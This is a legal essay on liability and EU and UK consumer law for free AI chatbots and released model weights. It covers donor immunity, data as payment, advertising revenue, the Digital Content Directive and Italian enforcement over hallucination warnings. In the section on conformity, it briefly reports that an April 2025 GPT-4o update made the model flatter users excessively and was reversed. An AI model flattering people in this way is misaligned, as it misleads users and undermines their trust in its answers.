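Under the US Bill Emerson Good Samaritan Food Donation Act of 1996, a person or business that in good faith gives apparently wholesome food to a non-profit organisation, for distribution to people in need, is not liable for harm from the food's condition. The protection covers strict liability as well as ordinary negligence. Since 2023 it has also covered some businesses, such as restaurants and grocers, that give directly to people in need.

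The Act protects donors only if the food meets the legal standards for quality and labelling, though it may be too old or misshapen to sell. Donors also remain liable for death or injury caused by their intentional misconduct or gross negligence. The Act defines gross negligence as conduct the donor knew was likely to harm somebody's health. For donors, this rule is close to Justice Willes's view in 1867. Congress adopted the rule because businesses that feared lawsuits were throwing away edible food.

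Charitable hospitals once had much broader protection. From the late nineteenth century, many American courts refused to let patients sue them for negligence. Judges reasoned that damages would drain money donated for the sick, or that patients who accepted charity gave up the right to complain. In 1942 a federal appeals court in Washington rejected the doctrine in the case of a nurse injured by a swinging door.

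New York's Court of Appeals followed in *Bing v. Thunig* (1957), holding a hospital responsible for its nurses. Isabel Bing was severely burned during an operation when a surgeon's hot instrument ignited antiseptic-soaked linen that the nurses should have removed. Hospitals had by then become large employers that charged most of their patients, and the judges thought an organisation should put justice before generosity.

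Most states have since abolished or restricted charitable immunity, but a New Jersey statute still protects non-profit organisations with religious, charitable or educational purposes from negligence claims by their beneficiaries. A private university there might try to rely on the statute if someone who had used its free model sued for negligence. A court would first have to accept that a person whose only connection to the university was downloading the model was a beneficiary.

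The food statute covers one kind of gift, on conditions the donor can check, while charitable immunity covered the organisation whatever it did. A university that publishes model weights has no equivalent of the food statute.

### The Bitcoin developers

In *Tulip v Van der Laan* (2023), the English Court of Appeal came close to deciding what the people who maintain free software owe its users. Tulip Trading, a company associated with the Australian computer scientist Craig Wright, said that it owned bitcoin worth about 4 billion dollars in April 2021 and that hackers had probably stolen its private keys, the secret codes needed to transfer the bitcoin. Tulip sued the developers of four bitcoin networks, seeking a software change that would move its bitcoin to safety.

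The source code was public and anyone could propose a change, but only people with the right password could put one into effect. Tulip argued that this control made the developers fiduciaries, people legally required to act with single-minded loyalty to someone else, as trustees are. The developers replied that they were a shifting group of contributors with no such power, and that if they made the change, the people whose computers ran the network would refuse to install it.

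The High Court judge, Mrs Justice Falk, held in 2022 that Tulip had no realistic prospect of success, even if its version of the facts was right. She doubted that owners had entrusted their property to a changing and unidentified group of developers. She also thought the developers could not realistically owe a duty to stay on and keep making updates.

Lord Justice Birss reached the opposite conclusion in stages, and the other two appeal judges agreed with him. The developers arguably had a duty not to add a feature for their own benefit that weakened the owners' security. They might also have to fix faults that people reported, because nobody else could. An owner who wrote a repair for a bug still needed the developers to accept it. Birss thought it a further but realistic step to a duty to rescue stolen bitcoin once a court had decided who owned it. His reasoning did not depend on whether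 anybody had paid the developers.

The Court of Appeal held only that there should be a trial on whether such a duty exists, and that the trial would first have to establish how much control the developers really had. The trial never took place because Tulip dropped the case in April 2024, according to Freshfields' *Self-proclaimed creator of Bitcoin found to have lied by English court*, soon after Wright had lost a separate case over his claim to have invented Bitcoin.

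The reasoning is also of limited use against someone who publishes weights. Bitcoin owners depend on the developers because they cannot repair the shared software themselves. A person who downloads a model can change that copy or stop using it, and the publisher cannot alter it. The company behind a free chatbot is closer to the position Tulip alleged the developers were in, since it alone can correct the model everyone uses. Even then, a duty to fix known faults would be easier to defend than a duty of single-minded loyalty, which would be hard to reconcile with showing users advertisements.

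### The university model and the released model

A strict liability claim against the university group would be weak in the United States. Nobody paid for the model, and the group was not promoting a business, so it neither "sells" nor "otherwise distributes" under section 20. A claimant might argue that a popular model can bring the group reputation and research grants, but almost any gift brings the giver some credit.

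A negligence claim is more promising. The group must at least disclose dangers that it knows about and users would not expect. It might also be liable under section 395 for careless training or testing, if a court accepts that it is a manufacturer and that weights are the kind of thing the section covers. In Germany, if publishing the weights is a donation, a downloader would probably have to show gross negligence, for example that the group ignored test results that any competent researcher would have taken seriously.

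The company that released the model is much more exposed to liability. Some people who try the free copy will become paying customers, as the distributor hoped would happen with the lotion sample. Section 20 requires only that the company provided the product to promote some commercial activity, and a company that advertises its paid service on the download page would find that hard to deny. It could object that a sample runs out and sends the user back to the shop, while downloaded weights are complete, never run out, and can even be sold as a service by rival hosts, but the section 20 test doesn't depend on that difference. The remaining obstacle to liability is whether weights are a product.

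For both publishers, when they learn of a fault matters because each download is a new act of supply. A group that discovers the overdose error in June and leaves its page unchanged knowingly supplies a dangerous model to everyone who downloads it in July, and even the rule in *Gagnon* would not excuse that. People who downloaded it in May are harder to protect. Section 10 of the *Restatement (Third)* can require a commercial supplier to warn earlier recipients, but one factor is whether the supplier can identify them, which is easier after a gated download.

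## Whether personal data counts as payment

Rules that impose lighter duties on givers assume that the giver gets nothing in return. But a company that runs a free chatbot can train its models on people's chats and sell advertising next to the answers. If these benefits count as payment, the user looks more like a customer than someone accepting a gift. Lawyers call what a party gives in return under a contract, whether money or something else, its counter-performance. Whether personal data can be counter-performance became a pressing question in the EU in December 2015, when the European Commission proposed a law on digital content that treated it as such.

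### How free AI services earn from their users

OpenAI started testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States in February 2026 and extended them to 31 European countries in August. By late October, ads were available in 89 countries, according to Zoltan's *Which AI Chatbots Show Ads?* (2026). They appear below answers on the Free plan and on Go, even though Go costs $8 a month in the US. According to OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT*, the company chooses ads based partly on the current conversation and the user's general location. If the user has personalisation switched on, it may also use past chats, saved memories and reactions to earlier ads. Advertisers receive totals of views and clicks but do not see the chats.

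Microsoft shows ads in its chatbot, Copilot. Meta AI has none, but Meta uses what people tell the chatbot to target ads on Facebook and Instagram, except in the EU, the UK and South Korea. Google's Gemini app and Anthropic's Claude had no ads in early December 2026, though Zoltan reports that Google was hiring someone to introduce them in Gemini. A free service without ads can still make money if enough of its users later subscribe.

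OpenAI treats European users somewhat differently. It launched ads in the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) and Switzerland without offering personalised ones. Under its *Europe privacy policy*, updated in August 2026, OpenAI relies on the user's consent for any personalised ads. For generic ads and for training models on chats, it relies on "legitimate interests", a ground in EU data-protection law that lets a company use data without asking first unless the person's interests outweigh the company's. Users can opt out of training, and the policy does not mention any loss of service if they do.

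People on ChatGPT's Free plan can turn off ads, but they then get fewer messages and lose some tools, such as image generation. If they reach the lower message limit, ChatGPT may show a banner offering a paid plan or a return to the version with ads.

### The case for treating data as payment

Personal data counts as payment in the ordinary sense only if it has value, the user gives it in return for the service, and the user is obliged to give it.

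Users give something of value, since advertisers pay to reach them. In *Free: Accounting for the Costs of the Internet's Most Popular Price* (2014), Chris Hoofnagle and Jan Whittington analysed this exchange using transaction cost economics, which counts the trouble of making a bargain and living with it as well as the price. People who hand over personal information usually cannot tell beforehand what the company will do with it, and they cannot take it back if the company changes its terms or a better rival appears. Hoofnagle and Whittington concluded that many companies misuse the word "free", and they criticised a court that had refused to treat users of a free service as consumers under Californian law.

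Whether users give data in return for the service depends on the data and the service. ChatGPT's banner comes close to an explicit exchange, because a user who agrees to see ads gets more messages. Training on users' chats is a weaker example. If people can switch it off and keep the same chatbot, their chats are more like a donation than a payment.

The Commission's 2015 proposal would have counted only data that the consumer "actively" provided, such as a name or photos, and not information that a device sends automatically. Metzger, Efroni and colleagues, in *Data-Related Aspects of the Digital Content Directive* (2018), thought this distinction should not matter. For example, a chatbot user types a question and the company works out the user's general location from their internet address, but it can use both to choose an ad.

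The requirement that users be bound to give their data is harder to meet. Users normally have a contract with the provider. Under OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use*, for example, a person forms one by accepting the terms or by using the service. But a user who opens an account and never types anything has broken no promise. Data could still count as payment despite this, because a customer with a pay-as-you-go phone doesn't have to make any calls either, yet pays for the ones he makes. The more serious difficulty is that users who have agreed to the use of their personal data can change their mind.

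### When users withdraw their consent

Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data-protection law, people can withdraw consent at any time, and withdrawing must be as easy as consenting. This makes personal data different from money, since a buyer cannot take back the price and keep the goods.

In *Consumer Data as Consideration* (2015), Carmen Langhanke and Martin Schmidt-Kessel argued that the business receives the consumer's consent to the use of the data, along with the data itself. They accepted that no contract may restrict the right to withdraw consent. In their view, data can still be counter-performance, but of a weaker kind than money, because a business cannot enforce the consumer's promise as it could enforce a buyer's promise to pay.

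A chatbot is a continuing service, so comparing it with a kettle is a little unfair. Withdrawing consent does not make the earlier use of the data unlawful, so the company keeps the benefit it has already gained, much as a gym keeps the fees for the months before a member leaves. Under section 327q of the German Civil Code, the contract remains valid when a consumer withdraws consent. The business may end a continuing contract at once if it cannot reasonably be expected to carry on, but it cannot claim compensation from the consumer.

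The GDPR requires consent to be freely given, and it may not be if people lose the service by refusing. The more plainly a company offers its chatbot in exchange for data, the easier it is to argue that the user is a paying customer, but the harder it is to argue that the user's consent is valid.

OpenAI avoids part of this problem in Europe by not relying on consent for training or generic ads. Users can object to that processing, but they have no consent to withdraw. A company in this position might argue that its users have not paid with their data, since it was entitled to use the data without their agreement. This argument fails because it would let a company make its service count as a gift just by choosing a different legal ground in its privacy policy, while collecting the same data and selling the same ads.

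### The objection that data is not a commodity

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), an independent authority that advises the EU institutions, opposed the Commission's wording in *Opinion 4/2017 on the Proposal for a Directive* (2017). It welcomed the aim of protecting people who use ostensibly free services, but argued that because the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights guarantees the protection of personal data, nobody can turn that right into a simple commercial transaction, even when the data is their own. The EDPS wrote that there may well be a market for personal data, just as there is for live human organs, but that legislators should not endorse either.

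The comparison between personal data and organs is overdrawn. The EU Charter of Fundamental Rights forbids making the human body and its parts a source of financial gain, whereas the GDPR lets people agree to the commercial use of their data. People can also make contracts involving other personal rights without giving those rights up. For example, a fashion model who sells a company permission to print her photograph keeps her right to control her image, even though the permission is clearly part of a bargain.

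The EDPS also had more practical objections. Companies use data to improve, personalise or secure a service, or they license the data to others, and a word such as "counter-performance" hides those differences. People who pay money know what they are handing over, while people who provide data have to work it out from vague phrases in a privacy policy. This describes the problem well, and Hoofnagle and Whittington had made a similar point. But it hardly justifies giving these users fewer rights, because people who can't tell what they are giving up need at least as much protection as people who can.

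Metzger and colleagues preferred to recognise data as counter-performance, because people who provide data do not really get the service for free and so deserve no less protection than people who pay. They saw that recognition might signal approval of the trade in personal data. Refusal would signal disapproval, but consumers would lose protection while the trade went on. The Commission had worried that treating the two groups differently would push companies towards data-funded business models. Metzger and colleagues thought this emphasis was misplaced and that equal treatment of consumers mattered more.

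The EDPS and its critics both wanted users of free services to have protection, but they disagreed about the reason for it. The EDPS suggested drawing on the EU treaties, which define services as normally provided for remuneration, or on the GDPR, which can apply whether or not anybody pays. EU lawmakers took a similar approach in the directive they adopted in 2019, which covers many consumers who provide data but does not call the data counter-performance.

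### What one person's data is worth

Published figures allow a rough estimate of what OpenAI earns from ads per ChatGPT user. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reports that at the end of August 2026, ChatGPT's ads were earning revenue at an annual rate of $1 billion and the service had more than a billion weekly users. That is about $1 per user per year. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) reports that the rate had reached $2 billion before the holiday shopping season and $3 billion after Cyber Monday on 30 November. With the same number of users, this would be $2 to $3 each, though the higher figure assumes that sales stay at a shopping peak all year.

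Meta's advertising business is much more mature. It earned $63.06 billion from ads between July and September 2026 and had an average of 3.64 billion daily users in September, according to Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026). That is about $17.30 per user for the quarter, or $69 a year at the same rate. Meta's (2026) figures for the previous quarter give about $16.50 per user.

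The ChatGPT figure understates what OpenAI earns from each person who sees ads, because the billion users include subscribers without ads and people in countries where OpenAI had not introduced them. All the averages are revenue, before the cost of running the service. They also combine the value of data with the value of attention, which a billboard owner can sell without knowing anything about the passers-by. Suppose a chatbot earned $6 a year from a user with personalised ads and $4 with generic ones. The data used for personalisation would then be worth $2, and the other $4 would come mostly from the user's attention and the topic of the current chat.

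Chats used for training are even harder to value. If a year of chats from a billion people made a model worth $1 billion more, the average contribution would be $1. But if one person opted out, the company couldn't measure any decline in the model, so that person's contribution would seem to be worth nothing. Some contributions are also much more useful than others. A pharmacist who corrects a wrong dosage probably helps more than someone who asks for birthday poems.

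In *Should We Treat Data as Labor?* (2018), Imanol Arrieta-Ibarra, Leonard Goff and colleagues, a group of economists and technologists, proposed paying people for such contributions. They objected that companies treat data as a by-product of consumption, which they may collect and keep, and argued for treating it as work instead. Since one person has almost no bargaining power against a large platform, they suggested that users could organise, as workers do in trade unions, and negotiate together. This is sensible, because a company can't ignore a hundred million users leaving at once.

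The proposal to treat data as labour fits ordinary chats less well. Someone who asks how to unblock a dishwasher wants to fix it, and any benefit to the company is incidental. Paying people according to how useful their chats are would also require the company to monitor them more closely. Finally, the labour theory supports a claim for wages, whereas the user in most disputes over a free chatbot wants a service that works or compensation for the harm it did.

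The amount may not matter much in deciding whether there was any payment at all. In *Chappell v Nestlé* (1960), Nestlé had offered records to people who sent in a small sum of money and three chocolate wrappers. The House of Lords held that the wrappers were part of the consideration, the English legal term for what each side gives in a bargain, even though Nestlé threw them away. A dollar of advertising revenue is worth considerably more than three wrappers. The amount would matter if a dissatisfied user asked for part of the price back, because a court would first have to determine the price.

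### "Free" services before the regulators

In 2018 Italy's competition and consumer authority fined Facebook €5 million for misleading people who were signing up. Facebook told them its website was free and always would be, but did not tell them clearly enough at that point that it would use their data commercially. The authority fined Facebook another €5 million for the way it shared data with other companies. Facebook argued that personal data cannot be sold, so only data-protection law applied. An administrative court in Rome rejected this argument in 2020, holding that data can have economic value in a consumer transaction, but it annulled the second fine. Italy's highest administrative court upheld the ruling in 2021.

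In 2019, however, a Berlin appeal court found the same slogan lawful because people understand "free" to mean that they pay no money. The federation of German consumer organisations had brought the case. The Italian and German courts were applying national versions of the same EU rules on misleading advertising. Neither had to decide whether a Facebook user has a paying customer's rights when the service is faulty, so even the Italian ruling supports a claim to those rights only indirectly.

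In *Yershov v. Gannett* (2016), the federal appeals court in Boston came closer to treating data as consideration. A man had used the free *USA Today* app, which sent another company a record of the videos he watched, his location and a number identifying his phone. A federal privacy statute protected him only if he was a renter, buyer or "subscriber". The court held that he could be a subscriber, partly because he had given valuable information in exchange for access. The ruling concerns the meaning of one word in one statute, and courts elsewhere have read that word more narrowly.

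The EU dispute over "consent or pay" concerns companies that charge users who refuse to have their data processed. In 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled, in a case about Facebook, that users must be free to refuse data processing the service does not need, and that those who refuse must be offered an equivalent alternative, "if necessary for an appropriate fee". Meta then offered Europeans a choice between agreeing to personalised ads and paying for ad-free Facebook and Instagram, at €9.99 a month on the web.

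The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data-protection authorities, responded in April 2024 that large platforms offering only these two options will usually not obtain valid consent and should consider adding a free version with less intrusive advertising. A year later, the European Commission fined Meta €200 million under the Digital Markets Act, a law for the largest platforms, because the company had not offered a comparable service that used less personal data between March and November 2024. Meta agreed to give EU users such a choice from January 2026.

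A fee that users can pay instead of giving their data looks very much like a price for that data, yet the regulators will not let a large platform make its users choose between the two. In Europe, OpenAI shows generic ads to people who do not consent to personalised ones, which resembles the third option that the Board recommended. It is less clear whether the free version without ads, which has lower limits, is a fair alternative or a penalty for refusing. When the ads arrived in August 2026, it was still uncertain how regulators would approach them, according to Euronews' *ChatGPT to start showing ads across Europe next week* (2026).

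### Payment by somebody else

The CJEU has since treated a free service as paid for without deciding whether personal data counts as payment. In *Inteligo Media* (2025), a Romanian publisher ran a legal news website. Anyone who opened a free account could read a few extra articles a month and received a daily newsletter with links to more. Full access required a paid subscription. The Romanian data-protection authority fined the publisher for sending the newsletter without valid consent. The publisher relied on an exception in the ePrivacy Directive, the EU's law on privacy in electronic communications. The exception lets a business advertise its own similar products to a customer whose email address it obtained in connection with a "sale", as long as the customer can easily opt out.

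The Court held that opening the free account could count as a sale. The law firm Taylor Wessing explains in *European Court of Justice backs the Advocate General* (2025) that indirect remuneration is enough, so the user did not have to pay directly. The free account promoted the paid subscription, and the publisher could recover the cost of the free account from subscription fees. This reasoning is close to the approach the EDPS suggested in 2017, because it depends on whether a service is remunerated, not on whether the user's data is a price.

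However, treating the free account as a sale helped the publisher in this case, because it then did not need consent to send its newsletter. The word "sale" also has a particular purpose in the ePrivacy Directive, and a court could read it differently in a law on faulty services or dangerous products. Even so, the decision makes it harder for a business to argue that a free version designed to attract subscribers is simply a gift.

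This reasoning fits the free chatbot well. Its paid plans could supply the indirect remuneration even if the company stopped showing ads and training on chats. The reasoning might also apply to the released model, because its publisher uses the free weights to attract customers for hosted access, although a person who downloads the weights may give the publisher no personal data. If the download requires a name and email address, but the publisher uses them only to record who has accepted the licence, it is hard to call them payment. The small firm behind the adapted app may have collected much more sensitive information, such as its users' medicines and symptoms, and its position depends on how it uses that information. The university group collects no data and has no paying customers, so its model would not count as paid for through either data or indirect remuneration.

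## EU consumer law: what a free AI service must deliver

Since January 2022, many EU consumers who get a digital service in return for personal data have had rights against the supplier if the service is faulty. These rights come from *Directive (EU) 2019/770* (2019), often called the Digital Content Directive. Each member state has written the rules into its own law and, within the Directive's scope, may not make them stricter or weaker. The Directive covers a free AI model only if a trader has a contract with a consumer and uses the consumer's data for more than supplying the service or meeting legal duties, and if no exclusion applies.

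### Which free services fall within the Directive

A trader is any person or organisation, public or private, that acts for purposes relating to its trade, business, craft or profession. A consumer is a person acting outside such purposes, such as a student who downloads a model out of curiosity. A programmer who downloads it for a client is not a consumer. The Directive covers models supplied either as hosted chatbots or as files of weights. A hosted chatbot is a digital service because it lets people create and process data. A file of weights is digital content, which means data produced and supplied in digital form.

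National law decides whether there is a contract. This is usually clear when a consumer opens an account with a free chatbot, because they accept the company's terms when they do so. It is less clear when someone uses a chatbot without signing in. OpenAI's European terms treat using the service as agreement, but courts in different countries may disagree about whether that is enough to form a contract.

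Article 3(1) extends the Directive to consumers who pay no money but provide personal data or promise to, unless the trader uses the data only to supply the service or meet its legal duties. The recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, give the example of someone who opens a social media account with a name and email address that the company also uses for other purposes.

The company behind the free chatbot trains its models on people's chats. This training is probably not part of supplying the chatbot, though the company might argue that it is because it improves the chatbot. The Directive's exclusion for open-source software separately allows suppliers to use data to improve security, compatibility or interoperability, which would be unnecessary if every improvement already counted as supply. A model trained on this month's chats also mostly benefits later users. It is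 even harder to argue that choosing an advertisement based on what somebody has just typed is part of answering their question.

Under this test, users who protect their privacy could have a weaker claim than other users when the service goes wrong. People on ChatGPT's Free plan can opt out of training and turn off ads. If OpenAI then used their data only to run the service, the Directive might no longer apply to them. A single further use of the data, such as emailing them offers of a paid plan, would bring them back within the Directive.

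Under Recital 25, the Directive also does not apply where the trader collects only metadata, such as details of the user's device or browsing history, unless national law treats this as a contract. Nor does it protect someone who has no contract and merely sees advertisements in order to get access. Suppose a website with no accounts or terms of use offers an AI translation tool with advertisements beside it. The owner earns money from each visitor, but a visitor who gets a useless translation has no rights under the Directive. This is hard to defend on economic grounds, because the owner might earn just as much from a visitor with an account. Member states may extend their own rules to these cases, and the Directive required the Commission to examine by June 2024 whether the EU should harmonise the rules on services supplied in exchange for viewing advertisements.

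### The open-source exclusion

Article 3(5)(f) excludes software that a trader offers under a free and open-source licence, if the consumer pays no price and the trader uses any personal data only to improve that software's security, compatibility or interoperability. Lawmakers explained that free software can contribute to research and innovation, and that they did not want to hinder it.

The exclusion makes little difference to the released model. Someone who downloads the weights from a public repository pays nothing and usually gives the publisher no personal data, so the Directive would not apply even without the exclusion. The exclusion matters only if the publisher collects personal data. A publisher that used downloaders' error reports only to fix security faults would keep the benefit of the exclusion, but it would lose that benefit if it used their email addresses to advertise its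 hosted service. A consumer who pays for the hosted version of the same model has the Directive's full protection.

It is also uncertain whether weights are "software". The Directive does not define the word, and recital 32 describes open-source software as software whose source code is openly shared. That description fits poorly with a model whose training code is secret. A court might still apply the exclusion to weights that anyone may use, change and redistribute, because lawmakers wanted to encourage those freedoms. The case for applying it to Moonshot's Kimi K3 is weaker, because large hosting businesses need a separate agreement to use the model commercially.

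A company that offers a free chatbot cannot rely on the exclusion just because the model behind it is open. The user gets access to a service on the company's computers, under the company's terms, not software under an open-source licence. If the company trains on the chats, it also uses personal data for a purpose the exclusion does not allow.

The university model falls most clearly outside the Directive because, although a public university can be a trader, nobody gives this research group money or data.

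### What a chatbot must do to conform

A digital service is in conformity when it meets the contract's requirements and reasonable expectations. Article 7 requires the service to have the quality and functions that the contract describes, and to suit any particular purpose that the consumer told the trader about and the trader accepted. The provider of a health app may well have accepted such a purpose if the app asks new users which illness they want help with and then signs them up.

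Article 8 adds an objective standard, so a trader cannot avoid liability by promising very little. The service must be fit for the purposes for which people normally use services of that type. It must also have the qualities, including security and continuity, that are normal for that type and that the consumer may reasonably expect.

Advertising and public statements by businesses earlier in the supply chain affect what consumers may expect. If the company that released a model claims that the model gives reliable medical advice, the small firm behind the adapted app may be held to that claim. The firm can avoid this by showing that it could not reasonably have known of the claim, that a correction had appeared in time, or that the claim could not have influenced the user's decision.

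A hosted chatbot must conform for as long as the contract lasts. The provider must supply the security updates it needs, and outages count as a lack of conformity if they are more than negligible or keep recurring. For a one-off download, the trader must supply updates for as long as the consumer may reasonably expect them. A defective update can itself be a lack of conformity. OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which made the model flatter users excessively and was soon reversed, may well be an example.

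Traders may make other changes to a continuing service if the contract allows them and gives a valid reason, the change costs the consumer nothing extra, and the trader explains it clearly. If the change makes the service worse in more than a minor way, the consumer can leave within 30 days, unless the trader offers to keep the old version running. This right does little for users of a free chatbot, who could leave anyway. Many would probably prefer to keep the old version, but the Directive does not give them a right to it.

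### Whether a false answer is a fault

Language models sometimes produce confident-sounding falsehoods, known as hallucinations. Most users know that this happens, so one wrong date in a history essay is unlikely to be a lack of conformity. The standard is objective, so a court would consider what a reasonable person may expect of a chatbot, even if this particular user believed everything it produced.

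If one chatbot invents legal cases far more often than its competitors, it lacks a quality that is normal for services of its type. Comparing chatbots is less helpful when they all share a weakness, because Article 8 requires a quality only if it is both normal and reasonably expected. But a service must also be fit for its normal purposes. If people commonly ask chatbots about medicines, a chatbot that often recommends dangerous doses is arguably unfit for one of those purposes, even if its rivals are no better.

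The confidence of a false answer may matter as much as its content. Users have reason to check an answer that comes with a warning that it may be wrong, but not an invented drug dose stated as confidently as a correct one. A reasonable consumer might therefore accept that a chatbot cannot answer everything correctly but still expect it to indicate when an answer is uncertain. Whether such warnings are normal for chatbots is a question of evidence, and the answer will change as models do.

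It is also debatable whether people should expect less of a free service. techUK, a British trade association, raised this objection to the Commission's 2015 proposal. In *Consumer Protection Rights and "Free" Digital Content*, Kelly and Swaby accepted that a reasonable consumer may expect lower quality from free content, but not that the consumer should have no enforceable expectations. Under the proposal, whether the consumer had given money or data could affect the standard where the contract was silent. The final Article 8 does not mention this factor, although recital 46 lets courts consider the circumstances of the case. A lower standard makes sense for speed or the number of messages, but it is much harder to defend for a dosage error, because people do not expect the safe dose to depend on whether they subscribe.

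### Proof and remedies

The consumer must show that the service does not conform. For a continuing service, the trader must then prove that it conformed during the contract. If a fault appears in a one-off download within a year, the trader must prove that the download conformed at the time of supply. Lawmakers put this burden on traders because traders know more about their own technology.

The rule helps chatbot users less than it helps someone whose new computer game will not start. A saved chat is enough to show that the model gave a wrong answer and when, so the parties will instead dispute whether the answer amounts to a lack of conformity. A user who asks the same question again may get a correct reply, and only the company is likely to know how often the model gets that kind of question wrong.

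If the claim succeeds, the trader must fix the fault free of charge, unless this is impossible or disproportionately expensive. A provider probably cannot guarantee that its model will never again get a dose wrong, but it could make the chatbot look up doses in a checked source or refuse to give them. If the trader fails to fix the fault, a paying customer can either get a price reduction or end the contract.

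A price reduction gives a free user nothing, because there is no price to reduce and the Directive does not put a money value on the data the user provides. To make up for this, Article 14 lets a consumer who provided only data end the contract even over a minor fault, while a paying customer can do so only if the fault is more than minor.

Ending a free contract mostly means closing an account. The GDPR governs the consumer's personal data. The trader must then stop using any other content the consumer created, such as stories, and return it on request. But the trader may keep using content it has combined with other data and cannot separate without disproportionate effort. A company that had already trained a model on someone's stories would probably rely on this exception.

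An injured user is more likely to want money. Recital 73 states that consumers should be able to claim compensation for harm caused by a lack of conformity, but the Directive leaves the rules on damages to national law because every member state already had such a right. Kelly and Swaby report that the 2015 proposal included its own right to damages, but only for harm to the consumer's digital content and hardware, so it would not have helped someone who took the wrong dose. The final version leaves national courts free to compensate that person, on conditions that may vary by country.

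### Who is liable, and who pays in the end

The Directive makes only the trader liable, the business that has the contract with the consumer. The user of the adapted app can therefore claim under it against the small firm, but not against the company that released the model. European Union lawmakers left claims against a developer who is not the trader to national law. Courts stopped requiring a contract between the parties, known as privity, for claims over physical injuries, but the Directive still requires one for claims over a digital service that does not work. A flatmate who borrows the user's phone to ask about her own medicine has no contract with either company, so she cannot claim under the Directive.

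Even the app's own user may have no claim under the Directive, because its application to a free app depends on how the firm uses personal data. If the firm uses people's symptoms or email addresses for advertising, the Directive applies. If it uses them only to answer questions, the Directive gives the user no rights over the same wrong dose, though she may still have a claim in negligence or under national contract law. The Directive's healthcare exclusion does not cover health apps that people can get without a health professional.

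When the small firm is liable, it may want to recover its losses from the company whose model caused the problem. Article 20 lets a trader pursue whoever is responsible in the "chain of commercial transactions", under conditions set by national law. But recital 78 says this right should not cover software supplied without a price under a free and open-source licence. If the error was in the original weights, the small firm would have to bear the cost itself. It would be better placed if it had paid for the company's hosted version of the same model, because the recital would not then protect the company.

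A recital helps courts interpret an article but is not a binding rule. The small firm could argue that the free release was commercial because the company used it to attract customers for hosted access. But recital 78 refers to the licence and the lack of a price, and neither depends on the supplier's motive. The argument would be somewhat easier with Kimi K3, whose licence is probably not open source, but the firm would still have to persuade a court that a free download is a commercial transaction.

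Protecting people who share software makes sense, because any business that used it could otherwise bring claims against them. But the same protection covers volunteers and the world's largest technology companies, and it can leave the smallest business in the chain to bear the whole cost.

### The UK: rights only for those who pay money

The UK's Consumer Rights Act 2015 requires digital content to be of satisfactory quality, fit for purpose and as described. Kelly and Swaby explain that these rights apply only if the consumer paid money for the content, or if it came free with something the consumer paid for and is not generally available without payment. Providing personal data does not count as payment. A chatbot's subscribers therefore have rights that people on its free plan lack, however much the company earns from the free users' chats. The rules also exclude the released model, the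 adapted app and the university model, because their users pay nothing.

The Act makes an exception if free content damages the consumer's device or other digital content. A person might rely on it if a downloaded model file contained malicious code that wiped her laptop, but not if the model's advice made her ill. Parliament also allowed the government to extend the rules to content supplied in return for something other than money, if consumers are suffering significant detriment.

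### Italy's cases over false answers

Suing over a free chatbot is rarely worth the cost, so public enforcement matters more. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans businesses from misleading consumers, and authorities can use it without showing that a service fails to conform. Italy's competition and consumer authority, the AGCM, used its national version of these rules against Facebook's "free" slogan before turning to chatbots in 2025.

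The authority opened a case against the two companies behind DeepSeek in April 2025, alleging that they had not warned users clearly enough about false answers, according to its December 2025 decision (AGCM, 2025). According to GALA's *Transparency of information and generative artificial intelligence*, DeepSeek had displayed only a general notice that its replies were "for reference only", with no Italian translation. DeepSeek responded that nobody in the industry knew how to eliminate hallucinations, and that it was already taking proper care by improving its training data and letting its models consult outside sources.

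The AGCM closed the case in return for binding commitments from DeepSeek. The company agreed to place a permanent warning in Italian under the box where users type, another on the registration page, and an extra one for questions on subjects such as medicine, law and finance. It also agreed to translate its terms of use and to work on reducing false answers.

AGCM's *The Italian Competition Authority secures transparent information on “hallucination” risks* (2026) describes similar commitments by the French developer Mistral and by NOVA AI, a service that gives access to several chatbots. NOVA AI also had to make clear that it merely provides a single interface to those chatbots and does not process their answers. So an intermediary can face questions under these rules even if it has not developed or changed a model.

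Because the AGCM accepted commitments without finding any infringement, the cases do not settle what the law requires, but they suggest that a warning in the terms of use will not satisfy the authority. The AI Act, the EU's dedicated AI law, would not itself have required DeepSeek or NOVA AI to give these warnings, as BDK Advokati's *AI hallucinations as a consumer protection issue* (2025) points out.

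The warnings could also weaken users' contract claims. A user who has seen "always verify" under every answer will find it harder to argue that she reasonably expected accuracy, though Article 8(5) requires more than a general warning before a consumer gives up the objective standard. DeepSeek's promise to reduce errors may help users more than the warnings do, since it can also help people who never read the warnings.

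The US Federal Trade Commission confirmed in September 2026 that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible dangers to consumers, according to the Associated Press article *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026).

### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), proposed on 11 November, would replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive with a regulation, which applies directly in every member state. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the Commission could enforce the rules itself in some large cross-border cases and fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide annual turnover. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, have not yet taken positions. The rules would apply 12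 months after they agree on a text and it enters into force.

The rules on misleading practices protect a consumer's "transactional decision". Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, note that the proposal would make clear that this term covers continuing to use a service as well as buying something, which they see as confirming an interpretation that has developed over the years. The change would make it harder for a company to argue that misleading the users of a free chatbot is harmless because they never buy anything.

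The proposal would also restrict how free services earn money. It would ban advertising based on profiles that use sensitive data, such as health information, so the adapted app could not target advertisements using profiles built from its users' symptoms.

Another provision concerns AI agents that can make purchases for consumers. If a merchant pays the agent's provider for proposing a deal, the agent would have to disclose this and get the consumer's confirmation, even if she had told it to act alone. The law firm William Fry explains in Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026) that an agent funded by subscriptions could buy without asking, while one funded by commissions would have to ask each time. Free agents funded by commissions would therefore be less convenient than paid ones.

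None of this would give the user of a free chatbot a stronger contractual claim over a wrong answer, because the remedies in the 2019 Directive would stay the same. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, the accompanying proposals would amend the Consumer Rights Directive and the ePrivacy Directive and replace the rules on cooperation between national authorities.

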